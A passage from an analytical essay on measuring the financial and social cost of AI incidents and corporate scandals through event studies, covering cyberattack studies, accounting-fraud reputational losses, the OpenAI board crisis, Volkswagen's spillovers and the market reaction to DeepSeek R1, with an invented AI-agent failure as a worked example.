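Maréchal and colleagues also compared types of incident and found that data breaches did more damage, with an average fall of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion, although the median was only $105 million. They tested 11 types, so about one would be expected to pass at the 10% level by chance. The data breach result was somewhat stronger than that level requires in one of the two versions of the test, and an influential 2003 study had already found that share prices fell after breaches of confidential data but not after other breaches, so the result is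 fairly believable. The evidence that health companies are especially vulnerable is weaker, because their average fall of 5.2% had a t-statistic of only −1.6.

#### A larger sample with a smaller effect

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali studied 776 news items about cyberattacks on US-listed companies over the same years. The average abnormal return was −0.15% on the day of the news (t = −2.16) and −0.30% over three days (t = −2.22). Over 11 days it was −0.39%, but returns over that period were too noisy for the result to be statistically significant.

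At first this looks like a contradiction, since one group of researchers found a significant effect and the other did not. Sample size explains most of it. The three-day returns in the larger study had a standard deviation of 3.8%, so the standard error of the average is

3.8% ÷ √776 ≈ 0.14%

which gives the reported t-statistic of −2.22. With only 126 incidents, the standard error would be 0.34%, and the same −0.30% would have a t-statistic of −0.9. A study as small as the first one had little chance of finding an effect as small as the second one's.

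This calculation also uses the actual spread of returns around the news, so it already allows for volatile news days. However, it does not allow for correlation between different companies' returns. An average correlation of just 0.0004 between the 776 returns would make the result insignificant, and some of the news items must have fallen close together, which could make their returns correlated. The evidence for a small average fall is reasonable, but the true effect could easily be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.6%.

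The dollar figure is much less reliable than the percentage. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali report that companies lost an average of $309 million on the day of the news. They multiplied the average return of −0.15% by the average market value of $206 billion, which would be right if large and small companies fell by the same percentage. For widely reported attacks, however, they found that small companies fell 0.79% over three days and large ones only 0.06%.

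Suppose that a $400 billion company falls by 0.06% and a $10 billion company by 0.79%. They lose $240 million and $79 million, an average of about $160 million. Multiplying their average fall of 0.425% by their average value of $205 billion gives $871 million, more than five times the actual average. To get a dollar total, an analyst should calculate each company's loss and then add up the losses.

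Some of the study's other comparisons are more useful for valuing an AI incident. Shares in companies reported as victims for the first time fell 0.79% over three days, while shares in those with earlier attacks fell 0.14%, which was not significant. This fits the idea that only the surprising part of the news moves the price. Attacks covered by widely read outlets led to a fall of 0.41%, against 0.05% for the rest. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali think that coverage itself increases the reaction, but it is at least as likely that big outlets choose to cover the attacks that matter most. Their result for severe attacks is based on 18 cases and adds very little.

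If Vendor's shares had fallen by the average 0.3% to 0.9%, the loss would be $150–450 million, well below the $1.4 billion estimated from its own share price. Both estimates deserve some weight. Vendor's failure was worse than the average cyberattack because it hit 1,000 customers at once, and a supplier's shares can fall much more than 1%, as CrowdStrike's did. But the average comes from hundreds of incidents, which suggests that $1.4 billion is more likely too high than too low.

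### What the AI samples can bear

Direct evidence on AI incidents is much scarcer. Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, studied five US financial companies and found an average short-term cumulative abnormal return of −21.04%. That is more than 20 times the largest of the cyber incident averages. For a company of Vendor's size, it would mean a loss of $10.5 billion.

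Five companies can be enough to detect an average fall of 21%, but only if their results were similar. The average would be significant at the 5% level if the standard deviation across the five was below about 17 percentage points. One extreme case could also account for most of the average. If one company lost 80% of its value and the other four lost 6% each, the average would be about −21%, but −6% would be a far better estimate for the next incident.

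The choice of companies is also a concern. Durongkadej and colleagues found that companies with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower operating cash flows than other companies. They present this as part of the incidents' effect on performance. But the causation could equally run the other way, since a company in financial trouble may spend less on testing its systems, and its shares may be falling for other reasons. This makes the 21% fall a poor forecast for a healthy bank.

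They also report that the wider financial industry fell by 0.13% over three days. An industry index normally moves far more than this in three days, so five incidents are weak evidence for such a small fall.

The cyber results give some idea of how large a convincing AI study would have to be. If three-day returns after AI incidents also have a standard deviation of 3.8%, a study would need about 110 incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting an average fall of 1%, and about 1,250 to have the same chance of detecting a fall of 0.3%. These figures hold only if the incidents are unrelated and each has a clear date, so the real requirements are higher.

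Incident databases now contain enough entries for a study of that size, but many of the entries are unsuitable. Allmendinger and colleagues matched thousands of incidents to only 328 companies, so the same companies recur, often with several incidents close together. A large share of AI incidents also involve companies so big that a $100 million loss would be indistinguishable from ordinary daily changes in their market value. Keeping only incidents with a clear news date and no other company news that day gives a cleaner sample, but it will over-represent incidents dramatic enough to make headlines, and its average loss will probably be too high for AI incidents in general.

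### Whether the first reaction predicts the eventual loss

All of this assumes that investors' first reaction is a fair, if noisy, forecast of the damage. Research on company acquisitions gives reason to doubt that assumption. *Event Studies* summarises work by Ben-David and colleagues (2026), who found no correlation between the abnormal return when a company announced an acquisition and measures of the value that the deal went on to create. The announcement return mostly reflected news about the buyer's own business rather than the deal.

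This is a serious problem for decades of research that uses announcement returns to judge acquisitions, but it applies only partly to AI incidents. Managers choose when to make an acquisition and how to pay for it, and investors can infer something about the buyer from both choices. Managers who pay with the company's own shares, for example, may think the shares are overpriced. Nobody chooses the date of a system failure, so the news contains less of this kind of signal. The cost of an outage is also often easier to estimate than the benefits of a merger, which may take years to appear.

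A failure can reveal that a company tested its product badly or that its managers ignored warnings, and investors will mark down the shares for those discoveries as well as for the cost of the failure. The incident exposes these problems but doesn't cause them. This distinction matters most for governance failures, where the news is almost entirely about the company itself. The collapse of iLearningEngines' shares is an extreme case, if the fraud charges are true.

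The Equifax breach shows how hard it is to check an initial fall in share price against later costs. Equifax's shares fell by about 14% on the first trading day after it disclosed the breach in September 2017, a loss of roughly $2.3 billion in market value, and by about 35%, or $6 billion, within six trading days. Its documented costs later came to at least $1.8 billion, including court-ordered security improvements. The one-day loss was fairly close to that figure, while the six-day loss was more than three times as large. But the documented costs leave out lost business, so the comparison can't settle which window gives the right damage figure. By 2019 the shares had returned to their earlier price, although the overall market had also risen.

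One case can't establish whether first reactions are reliable. A proper test would compare the abnormal return for each of a large number of incidents with the company's legal bills, lost sales and repair costs several years later. Until someone does this for AI incidents, the $1.4 billion for Vendor is best described as what investors appeared to think the news was worth on the day, with an interval from a $3.36 billion loss to a $0.56 billion gain.

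## What scandals and governance failures cost the firms behind them

Vendor's shareholders lost an estimated $1.4 billion, but a share price does not show why investors marked the company down. They may have expected lawsuits, or feared that customers would leave, or decided that Vendor had never been worth $50 billion. Economists who study corporate scandals separate these reasons by splitting the fall in a firm's value into three parts:

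fall in value = earlier overpricing + expected legal cost + reputational loss

Earlier overpricing is the part of the old price that rested on false information. It would disappear once the truth came out, even if nobody sued and every customer stayed. Expected legal cost covers fines, settlements and compensation. Reputational loss is what remains after subtracting the other two. It is meant to measure the profit a firm will lose as customers leave or demand better terms and lenders and suppliers charge more.

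### A remainder that absorbs every error

Suppose that investors expected Vendor to pay $200 million in compensation, fines and legal fees, and that the company had always been honest about its finances and its product.

reputational loss = $1.4 billion − $0 − $0.2 billion = $1.2 billion

Nobody observes the $1.2 billion directly, so an error in either of the other parts changes it by the same amount. An AI company's shares could realistically be overpriced, and investors already sue over exaggerated claims about AI.

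| Assumption | Overpricing | Legal cost | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $0 | $200 million | $1.2 billion |
| Investors expected a larger legal bill | $0 | $500 million | $900 million |
| Vendor had exaggerated the agent's reliability | $400 million | $200 million | $800 million |
| Both | $400 million | $500 million | $500 million |

The remainder also includes all the noise in the share price. Subtracting $200 million of legal costs from the 95% interval for Vendor's total loss leaves a reputational part that ranges from a loss of $3.16 billion to a gain of $0.76 billion.

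Some of the remainder may have little to do with reputation. If investors expect Vendor to spend $150 million rebuilding its agent, that cost is neither overpricing nor a legal penalty, so the method counts it as reputational even if no customer leaves. The method also counts whatever Vendor spends to win customers back as reputational. Little research has examined how firms respond to a loss of reputation, as Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2026) note in *Hacking corporate reputations*, so analysts have few figures to help them separate these costs.

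### What 585 companies lost by misstating their accounts

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) provides the main evidence on the size of the three parts. It covers all 585 companies that the SEC and the US Justice Department pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002, and follows the cases until November 2005.

For each company, the researchers identified the days on which investors learned something new. The first news was usually a warning sign, such as a correction to earlier accounts or the departure of an auditor. News of an investigation, formal charges, lawsuits and settlements followed, often over several years. The researchers calculated the abnormal return on each of these days, converted it to dollars and added up the amounts. The warning sign brought the largest fall, averaging 25% in one day.

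They had enough data to split the loss for 384 of the companies, which lost 38% of their value on average.

| Part of the loss | Total | Share of loss | Per dollar of overpricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier overpricing | $37.4 billion | 25% | $1.00 |
| Fines and class-action settlements | $13.6 billion | 9% | $0.36 |
| Reputational loss | $101.5 billion | 67% | $2.71 |
| Total | $152.5 billion | | $4.08 |

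For every dollar a company had inflated its value by, it lost that dollar and another $3.08. Legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million across all 585 companies, and the reputational loss was about 7.5 times the total of all penalties. Karpoff and his co-authors were arguing against a widespread belief that companies got away with accounting fraud. If their split between penalties and reputational loss is roughly right, people who believed this were counting only the legal penalties.

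The accuracy of the estimate depends mostly on the overpricing figure. To calculate it, Karpoff and colleagues multiplied each company's largest one-year asset write-down during its case by the typical ratio of market value to book value in its industry. If a company reports $10 million of assets that don't exist, and investors in its industry pay $1.50 per dollar of assets, the overpricing is $15 million.

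This method can overstate the overpricing, and so understate the reputational loss, because companies also write down assets for ordinary reasons, such as closing a division. It can also understate the overpricing, because a fixed ratio doesn't account for the false hopes that a fraud creates. Suppose a software company reports profits of $10 million, and investors pay 30 times that because they expect rapid growth. It actually earns $8 million and is growing slowly, which would justify 15 times profits. Its honest value is $120 million instead of $300 million, so the overpricing is $180 million. An analyst who corrects the profits but keeps the multiple at 30 finds only $60 million of overpricing and mistakes the other $120 million for lost reputation.

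When Karpoff and colleagues raised the ratio by 50%, the reputational loss was still more than five times the legal penalties. On their totals, overpricing would have to be about 3.7 times their estimate to eliminate the reputational loss. An error that large is unlikely across hundreds of mostly ordinary companies, but much more plausible for a single AI company whose share price rests on growth forecasts. If the prosecutors are right about iLearningEngines, nearly all of the fall in its share price was overpricing, and it had few real customers and therefore little reputation with customers to lose.

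The sample may also contain too many large falls in share price, because regulators are probably more likely to investigate a company whose shares have just collapsed. But 190 of the 384 companies failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, so the study is missing what their shareholders lost after that. The 194 survivors had an even larger reputational loss, at $3.83 per dollar of overpricing.

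These averages don't give a reliable multiplier for estimating the cost of the next scandal. The average company lost $397 million, but the median company lost $21 million, because a few very large frauds account for most of the total. Regulators fined 47 of the 585 companies. Since the median company paid neither a fine nor a settlement, multiplying its penalties by 7.5 would give an estimated reputational loss of zero.

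Individual legal costs are also hard to measure. WorldCom, a telecommunications company, faced a fine of $2.28 billion that was later cut to $750 million, and the study used the first figure. The difference of about $1.5 billion is small compared with a total of $101.5 billion, but it could easily determine whether WorldCom itself appeared to have suffered a reputational loss.

Reputation made up a larger share of the loss at companies that spent money on research and at those with many intangible assets, such as software and brands. Both descriptions fit AI developers well. The evidence is fairly weak, since each result is significant only at the 10% level. A sensible explanation is that customers who can't inspect a product have to trust the seller, and that is harder after the seller has been caught being dishonest.

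### A cleaner test from Britain

In the American cases, news leaks out over years, and investors have to guess the eventual penalty. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) uses British cases, which have neither problem. From 2001 to early 2011, British financial regulators normally announced a case only once, after finishing it, and published the fine and any compensation at the same time. Private lawsuits by investors were almost unknown. A researcher could therefore subtract the actual legal cost from the firm's loss in market value on the day of the announcement.

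The researchers started with 341 announcements and kept 40. They removed those about individuals or unlisted firms, and those where the news had leaked, the compensation was unclear or the company had released other important news. They did not subtract any overpricing. Most cases, such as those about mis-selling investments, did not involve false accounts, and where a company had announced important news late, the share price already reflected that news months before the regulator announced the penalty.

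| Average, as a share of company value | Harm to customers or investors | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 26 | 14 |
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fines and compensation | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Reputational effect | −2.31% | +0.43% |

Companies that mistreated their own customers or investors lost far more than they had to pay. The study could detect no loss for companies that wronged anyone else, even though their fines were larger on average.

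Armour and colleagues describe the reputational loss as nearly nine times the fines. That roughly fits the averages, which were 1.41% of company value for the reputational loss and 0.15% for the fines. But the companies also paid compensation worth 0.12%, and the reputational loss is only about five times the fines and compensation together. Even this may be high for an ordinary dispute. Armour and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Haslem, Hutton and Smith that found smaller reputational losses in a large sample of corporate lawsuits, perhaps because it included less serious cases.

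Vendor's estimated reputational loss of $1.2 billion is 2.4% of its value, close to the British average for harm to customers. This makes the estimate only slightly more believable, because larger companies tended to lose a smaller share of their value.

### The frauds that nobody finds

These studies cover only the companies that regulators caught. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated how many others escape, using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001. The collapse forced Andersen's clients to find new auditors and gave journalists, investors and short sellers reason to examine them closely. Earlier research had found these clients no more likely than other companies to misstate their accounts. So if old frauds came to light three times as often among them as elsewhere, no more than about a third of frauds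 normally come to light.

The best estimate was that 33% of frauds become public, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. In an average year, about 3.4% of large US companies were committing a securities fraud that later became public. Dividing by 0.33 gives an estimate of about 10% for all such frauds, including those that never became public. These are alleged frauds, since the companies settled before a court could rule on intent.

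Dyck and colleagues then estimated the cost using a reputational loss of 25% of company value for detected frauds, which is two-thirds of the 38% fall reported in the 2008 study. For undetected frauds they used 10.9%, the amount by which shares in companies with suspicious-looking accounts trailed other shares over a year.

cost of an average fraud = 0.33 × 25% + 0.67 × 10.9% ≈ 15.6% of company value

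annual cost = 10% × 15.6% ≈ 1.6% of the value of all listed companies

For 2021, this comes to $830 billion. The figure is probably too high, because a company loses the 25% only once, when its fraud becomes public, but the 10% includes every company committing fraud that year. The detected frauds in the data lasted nearly two years on average, so the calculation counts the one-time loss about twice. Spreading that loss over the length of each fraud would reduce the total to about $620 billion.

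Even the lower figure measures shareholders' losses, not society's. It leaves out harm to lenders and employees and includes business lost to honest competitors.

### Why polluters lose little beyond the fine

Research on harm to outsiders extends well beyond the 14 British cases. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies accused of breaking environmental laws lost a statistically significant amount of market value, but the loss was about as large as the legal penalties. Companies that faced larger penalties lost more.

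According to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and measured abnormal returns over the two days around the first press report. Shares fell by 1.69% on average after allegations and by 1.58% after formal charges. For the 148 violations with penalty data, the average fine or damage award was $13.2 million, and the average clean-up or compliance cost was $93.6 million.

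Legal penalties in these cases averaged 2.26% of a company's value, but the shares fell by only 0.62%. The gap of 1.64 percentage points is more likely to mean that investors had already marked the shares down before the first press report, especially if that report announced a settlement, than that polluting had improved the companies' reputations. Without the cases first reported at settlement, the reputational part was 20.5% of the loss, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

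A result like this is fragile because legal costs account for nearly the whole loss, so a modest error in estimating them can create or eliminate the reputational loss that remains. In an earlier version of the research, Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, could explain very little of the variation in penalties between companies, so an analyst has little basis for estimating the penalty investors expected in any single case. The average over many cases is more reliable. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the original result, then repeated the study with newer data and again found an insignificant reputational loss. Share prices fell less in the newer data, and fines had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the value of the companies.

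The usual explanation is that customers act in their own interest. If a bank has sold its customers unsuitable investments, they have good reason to think it might do so again, and they will leave or demand better terms. But a steelmaker's customers may disapprove of it polluting a river 500 miles away and still place their next order, because the steel is no worse. Investors understand this, so they reduce the steelmaker's valuation by little more than the expected fine.

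### AI that harms strangers

The same reasoning applies to AI, because many of the people whom AI systems harm never chose to use them. Examples include a schoolgirl whose classmates generate fake nude pictures of her and a man whom police wrongly arrest because a face-recognition system picked him out. Neither is a customer of the company that supplied the system. If the pattern from pollution holds, a fall in the supplier's share price will reflect what such people can win in court but miss most of the harm they can't prove or have no right to sue over.

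The gap could be large. Suppose two AI failures each do $100 million of damage. One harms the supplier's own customers and costs shareholders $1.4 billion, as at Vendor. The other harms strangers, who have a one-in-five chance of winning full compensation. If customers do not react to the second failure, shareholders lose an expected $20 million, or 0.04% of Vendor's value. That loss is 70 times smaller than the first, for the same damage, and no event study could detect it.

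AI companies may lose more than these findings suggest, for several reasons. First, the British evidence is weaker than it looks. Seven of the 14 cases involved failures to report transactions and four involved money-laundering rules, so most had no identifiable victim for anyone to sympathise with. The average is also imprecise enough to be compatible with a reputational loss of up to about 1.6%. The pollution studies are much better evidence because pollution has victims.

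A more serious objection is that customers can learn something about a product from the harm it does to a stranger. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian whom another car had just hit and dragged her about 20 feet. She was not a passenger, but anyone considering a ride could reasonably worry about how the car would behave in an emergency. California suspended Cruise's permits later that month and accused the company of withholding video of the incident. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. That loss clearly cannot all be attributed to the accident, because the business was already losing a great deal of money, but the case shows how a company that needs a licence can lose far more than it pays in fines. Volkswagen's emissions cheating, which also hurt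 other carmakers' shares, is similarly hard to classify because it harmed the people who breathed the exhaust and also deceived the buyers.

Business customers may also fear being sued themselves. A newspaper that uses a chatbot, for example, has reason to drop it after the chatbot defames somebody on another company's website. This gives customers a reason to care about injuries to strangers, but only where those strangers can sue.

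Equifax sells credit reports to lenders, so the people whose data it lost were mostly not its customers. That makes its breach a rough test of whether only legal costs mattered to investors. If so, the fall in its market value should have been close to the eventual bill. The first day's fall roughly matched the documented costs, but the fall over six days was more than three times as large. Investors may have expected worse penalties than Equifax received, or feared that lenders and lawmakers would turn against it, and the share price alone doesn't show which.

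The rule probably holds for harms that are remote from the customer's own use of the product, such as fake images or damage to public debate. It is much less reliable when the harm reveals a fault that could hurt customers too, or when the company depends on a regulator's permission. For remote harms, a fall in share price will be a poor measure of the damage and a weak deterrent. Wehrly's *CEJS Fellowship Summary* sets out the standard principle that a company's expected penalties should add up to the full social cost of what it did, so legal penalties must be larger where reputational ones are small. Armour and colleagues drew the same conclusion in a VoxEU column, arguing that regulators should penalise wrongs against third parties much more heavily than wrongs against customers.

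### OpenAI's board crisis

All of these studies depend on a share price, and OpenAI did not have one when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday, November 17, 2023. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Over the following days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. By the next Wednesday, Altman had agreed to return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were set to leave the board.

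This was a governance failure by almost any interpretation, but its cost depends on what went wrong. If the board was right that it could not trust Altman, supervision had already broken down and the crisis partly revealed that problem; otherwise, the dismissal itself caused the damage. A law firm's review, completed in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and found that Altman's conduct had not required it. This supports the view that the dismissal caused the damage, although a new board had taken charge of the review by then.

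The most direct evidence of OpenAI's value is a sale of employees' shares. Before the crisis, investors were preparing to buy at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The sale went ahead in the following months at a valuation of $80 billion or more, according to press reports. The apparent loss is between zero and $6 billion, which is within the reports' margin of error.

But the two sides had largely settled the price before the crisis, and OpenAI was growing quickly. If it would otherwise have been worth $100 billion by the time of the sale, an unchanged price of $86 billion would hide a loss of $14 billion. A sale completed after the rescue also doesn't measure what was at risk during the weekend. If there was an even chance that most of the staff would leave and take 90% of the company's value with them, the expected loss was about $39 billion, and nearly all of it disappeared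 when Altman returned.

The share price also doesn't measure the non-profit's loss of control over the company. This matters more at OpenAI than at most companies because its board ran a non-profit with a stated duty to humanity, and investors came second. If the crisis showed that the board could not in practice dismiss a chief executive, the non-profit lost some of its control. Investors might regard that as good news, in which case a serious governance failure would raise the share price.

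Microsoft, unlike OpenAI, had a daily share price. The news broke about half an hour before the market closed on Friday, and Microsoft's shares ended the day down 1.7%, a loss of about $47 billion. On Monday, after Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman, they rose 2.1% to a record close. Neither movement is unusual for one day. Microsoft reportedly had a claim on up to 49% of the profits of OpenAI's commercial arm. At the share-sale price, that stake was worth about $42 billion, or 1.5% of Microsoft's own value, so even losing all of it would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary trading.

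Microsoft's share price could also rise because of OpenAI's loss. If OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft, OpenAI would have lost most of its value, but Microsoft would have gained the people who had created it. Monday's rise could therefore have been a sign that the crisis had seriously harmed OpenAI, rather than that it had done little harm.

Staff departures are the third possible measure, but they are hard to interpret. Hardly any of the people who signed the letter left that month. Several senior figures left later. The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024, as did Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with him, and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, left that September. Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", so the board crisis may have been a symptom of the same dispute over priorities rather than the cause of his departure. AI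 researchers also change jobs often, so an analyst would need to know how many would have left anyway. Even a reliable count would not give a dollar figure, since losing one leading researcher may cost a company more than losing 50 other employees.

A stock market listing solves only part of this problem. An employee share sale in October 2025 valued OpenAI at $500 billion. With the 2% daily standard deviation assumed for Vendor, a listed company of that size would have to lose nearly $20 billion in value in a day before an event study could distinguish the loss from random variation. If OpenAI's shares had been trading in November 2023, they might well have collapsed on the Monday and recovered by the Wednesday. Investors who sold on the Monday would have lost large sums, but most of that money would have gone to the investors who bought their shares.

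## Separating transfers between firms from losses to society

Investors who sell in a panic lose money to those who buy from them, and much of what customers lose in an AI incident also ends up with someone else. To find the social cost, an analyst has to add up the gains and losses of everyone affected.

### A ledger for the invented incident

The vendor's customers had a private loss of $131 million, made up of the $75 million net direct loss and $56 million of margin on sales they never recaptured. Strangers who kept mistaken payments gained $15 million. The customers' rivals gained $36 million, the 40% margin on the $90 million of sales they picked up.

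| | Repairs | Wrong payments | Margin on sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | −$60 million | −$15 million | −$56 million | −$131 million |
| Strangers | | +$15 million | | +$15 million |
| Customers' rivals | | | +$36 million | +$36 million |
| Everyone | −$60 million | $0 | −$20 million | −$80 million |

The social cost is therefore $80 million, the sum of the repairs and the lost output. If Vendor compensated the customers, part of their loss would move to Vendor's shareholders, but the bottom row would not change.

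The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the ledger omits shoppers' losses, which nobody's accounts record. Someone who would have paid $100 for a $70 coat loses $30 of value if the sale never happens, and a shopper who bought from a rival may have settled for a coat they liked less.

The same exercise for shareholders gives a much larger number. Suppose investors expect other sellers of AI agents to win some of Vendor's business, and these competitors rise in value by $0.5 billion.

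combined shareholder loss = $1.4 billion − $0.5 billion = $0.9 billion

The combined figure of $900 million is 11 times the social cost, and most of it may still consist of transfers. The earlier example assumed that investors expected $200 million in compensation, fines and legal fees, and most of that money would go to customers or the government. Investors might also have expected Vendor to cut its prices by $30 million a year to keep its customers. If they require a 5% return, those cuts would reduce Vendor's value by $600 million and give customers savings worth the same amount. Together, the two items would explain $800 million of the $900 million. The remainder might be the cost of rebuilding the agent, a rise in the return that investors demand, or noise. The combined figure also omits unlisted competitors and any customer losses that Vendor never has to pay for.

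### When an incident moves the whole industry

An incident can help or hurt a firm's competitors, because some customers move to them while others start to distrust every firm that sells the same kind of product. Either effect distorts an event study that uses an industry index as its baseline.

Suppose the index contains only Vendor's competitors, which are together worth $100 billion, and Vendor's shares normally move one for one with the index. Without the failure, the index would have fallen 1.2% that day, so Vendor's true abnormal return is −2.8%.

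| Effect of the failure on competitors | Estimated loss at Vendor | True loss at Vendor | True loss to all shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
| They win customers and rise 0.5% | $1.65 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Distrust spreads and they fall 1% | $0.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $2.4 billion |

If competitors' share prices rise in response to the incident, the estimate exaggerates Vendor's loss, as in the earlier example where the index rose 0.5%. If they fall, the estimate leaves out part of Vendor's loss, because the analyst attributes that part to a bad day in the industry. The estimate for Vendor is therefore lowest when shareholders as a whole lost the most.

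In Brattle's example of Intel and AMD, Intel disclosed on July 23, 2020 that its next generation of manufacturing technology faced long delays. Intel's shares fell by about 16% the next day, and AMD's rose by about 17%. If AMD made up 5% of an industry index, its rise alone would lift the index by 0.85% and overstate Intel's abnormal loss by about the same amount. But if Intel made up 10% of the same index, its own fall would lower the index by 1.6%, and together the two moves would understate Intel's abnormal loss. Removing AMD from the index but leaving Intel in would then make the estimate worse.

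Good news about one firm can also raise its competitors' share prices. In June 2021, US regulators approved Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, and shares in Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar drug, rose as well. Measuring Biogen's gain against an index that includes Eli Lilly would understate it.

Brattle suggests checking the result by dropping the affected companies from the index, using only the overall market as a baseline, or looking at price movements within the day. Each check has a drawback. Dropping the affected companies may leave few firms in the index, and a market-only baseline no longer removes unrelated news about the industry. The competitors' gain is also hard to verify. If the daily noise in their combined value has a standard deviation of 1%, a rise of 0.5% is well within an ordinary day's movement, so an event study could not confirm the $0.5 billion in Vendor's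 ledger.

### Volkswagen's scandal and other German carmakers

Sales data can show a spillover more directly. In September 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) studied what happened to the other German carmakers, whom the regulators had not accused.

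The study combined two methods. The first, difference-in-differences, compares the change in German carmakers' sales with the change at other carmakers, much like the earlier comparison of Jaguar Land Rover with Nissan. The second estimates how buyers trade off price against a car's other qualities, so lost trust can be expressed in dollars.

Bachmann and colleagues found that buyers valued the other German manufacturers' cars at $2,057 less on average, which reduced those manufacturers' annual sales by 34.6%. An earlier version of the study with different figures still circulates. In it, they estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart lost US sales of about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion. Distrust caused most of the loss, and a wider move away from diesel added to it, but customers switching from Volkswagen offset part of it.

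The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the 34.6% reduction is an estimate of the effect of distrust alone and depends on a model of how many cars BMW and Mercedes-Benz would otherwise have sold. Their actual US sales fell only about 5% in 2016, from roughly 700,000 cars in 2015.

The $5.2 billion is lost revenue, not a social cost. It includes the cost of building the cars, and most people who decided against a BMW presumably bought something else. If BMWs were as good as ever, the buyers who switched were worse off because they ended up with a car they would otherwise have liked less. But a $2,057 drop in perceived value would only sway buyers who had preferred the BMW by less than that amount, so the loss for 105,000 buyers is at most $216 million, about 4% of the lost revenue.

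Even this assumes that the distrust was mistaken. In 2020 Daimler, then the parent company of Mercedes-Benz, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle US claims that it had also cheated on diesel emissions, so some of the buyers who avoided its cars had made a good guess. The AI equivalent of "German engineering" could be a model that many suppliers build their products on. If that model has a fault, customers are right to distrust all of those suppliers, and the fall in the suppliers' value reflects a risk that existed before the incident.

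### Nvidia's $593 billion

The chipmaker Nvidia had the largest one-day fall in market value of any company after another company launched a product that harmed nobody. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that anyone could download and run. On January 27, after investors saw how well R1 worked, Nvidia lost $593 billion, or 17% of its value, according to StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption*.

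*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) attributes the fall mainly to DeepSeek's claims about cost. DeepSeek said the computing to train its base model cost about $5.6 million, while an outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 was $79 million. If good models needed so little computing, AI companies might buy fewer chips. Semiconductor shares fell by 9.1% on average, while Amazon and Meta, which buy many chips, rose by 0.2% and 1.9%. The S&P 500 fell by 1.5%. Nvidia made up roughly 7% of the index and accounted for about 1.2 points of that fall, so the rest of the index barely moved.

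The gains to buyers are harder to see. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, compared US companies that had discussed generative AI on earnings calls with those that had not, excluding companies that supply it. Over the six trading days to January 28, the first group's shares returned 1.2% more, after adjusting for the market, company size and how cheap the shares were. Zhao converts this difference to $200.4 billion across 733 companies. AI providers and their hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%.

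The dollar figure is probably too high. It applies an average percentage to companies of very different sizes, and the gains were larger at companies that were short of finance, which tend to be small. It also can't simply be subtracted from Nvidia's $593 billion loss, because it measures how much better one group did than another, and both groups could have lost money. But the buyers' shares kept their gains over the following month, which suggests the gains were not just a brief burst of enthusiasm.

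DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (fragments of words) of output from R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from its comparable model, o1-preview. The transfer saved a customer who switched $57.81 and took at least that much revenue from OpenAI. To the extent that R1 needed less computing, the saving was also a gain to society, because chips and electricity became available for other work. Taboga cites an estimate that moving more work to open models would save about $25 billion a year. If those savings lasted forever, they would be worth $500 billion at a 5% return, nearly as much as Nvidia lost. Few customers had switched when researchers made that estimate, so it is a rough measure of buyers' potential rather than actual gains.

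Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Cheaper models led people to use AI far more, and the collapse in chip demand investors feared in January 2025 did not happen. That doesn't prove the investors were wrong, because revenue might have grown even faster without R1.

In July 2026 the S&P 500 again fell by 1.5% when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. This time Nvidia fell by only 4.6%, while two other Chinese AI companies, Zhipu and MiniMax, fell by 35.1% and 17.1%. Kimi K3 cost only 29% less to run through a standard set of tests than OpenAI's leading model, so buyers had less to gain, and investors seem to have treated it mostly as a new competitor for the same customers. Moonshot had no stock market listing, so its gain did not appear in any index. Taboga did not adjust either set of returns for the market, and other news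 arrived on both occasions, including an escalation of the US-Iran war in July 2026. The difference in which companies fell most is therefore better evidence than the size of any one fall.

Transfers between firms are common. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases of leading AI models. Over six trading days, shares that usually rise on good news for AI outperformed those that usually don't by 1.7%, or 0.9% after further adjustments. This difference doesn't show whether the combined value of the two groups rose or fell.

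### Software shares in early 2026

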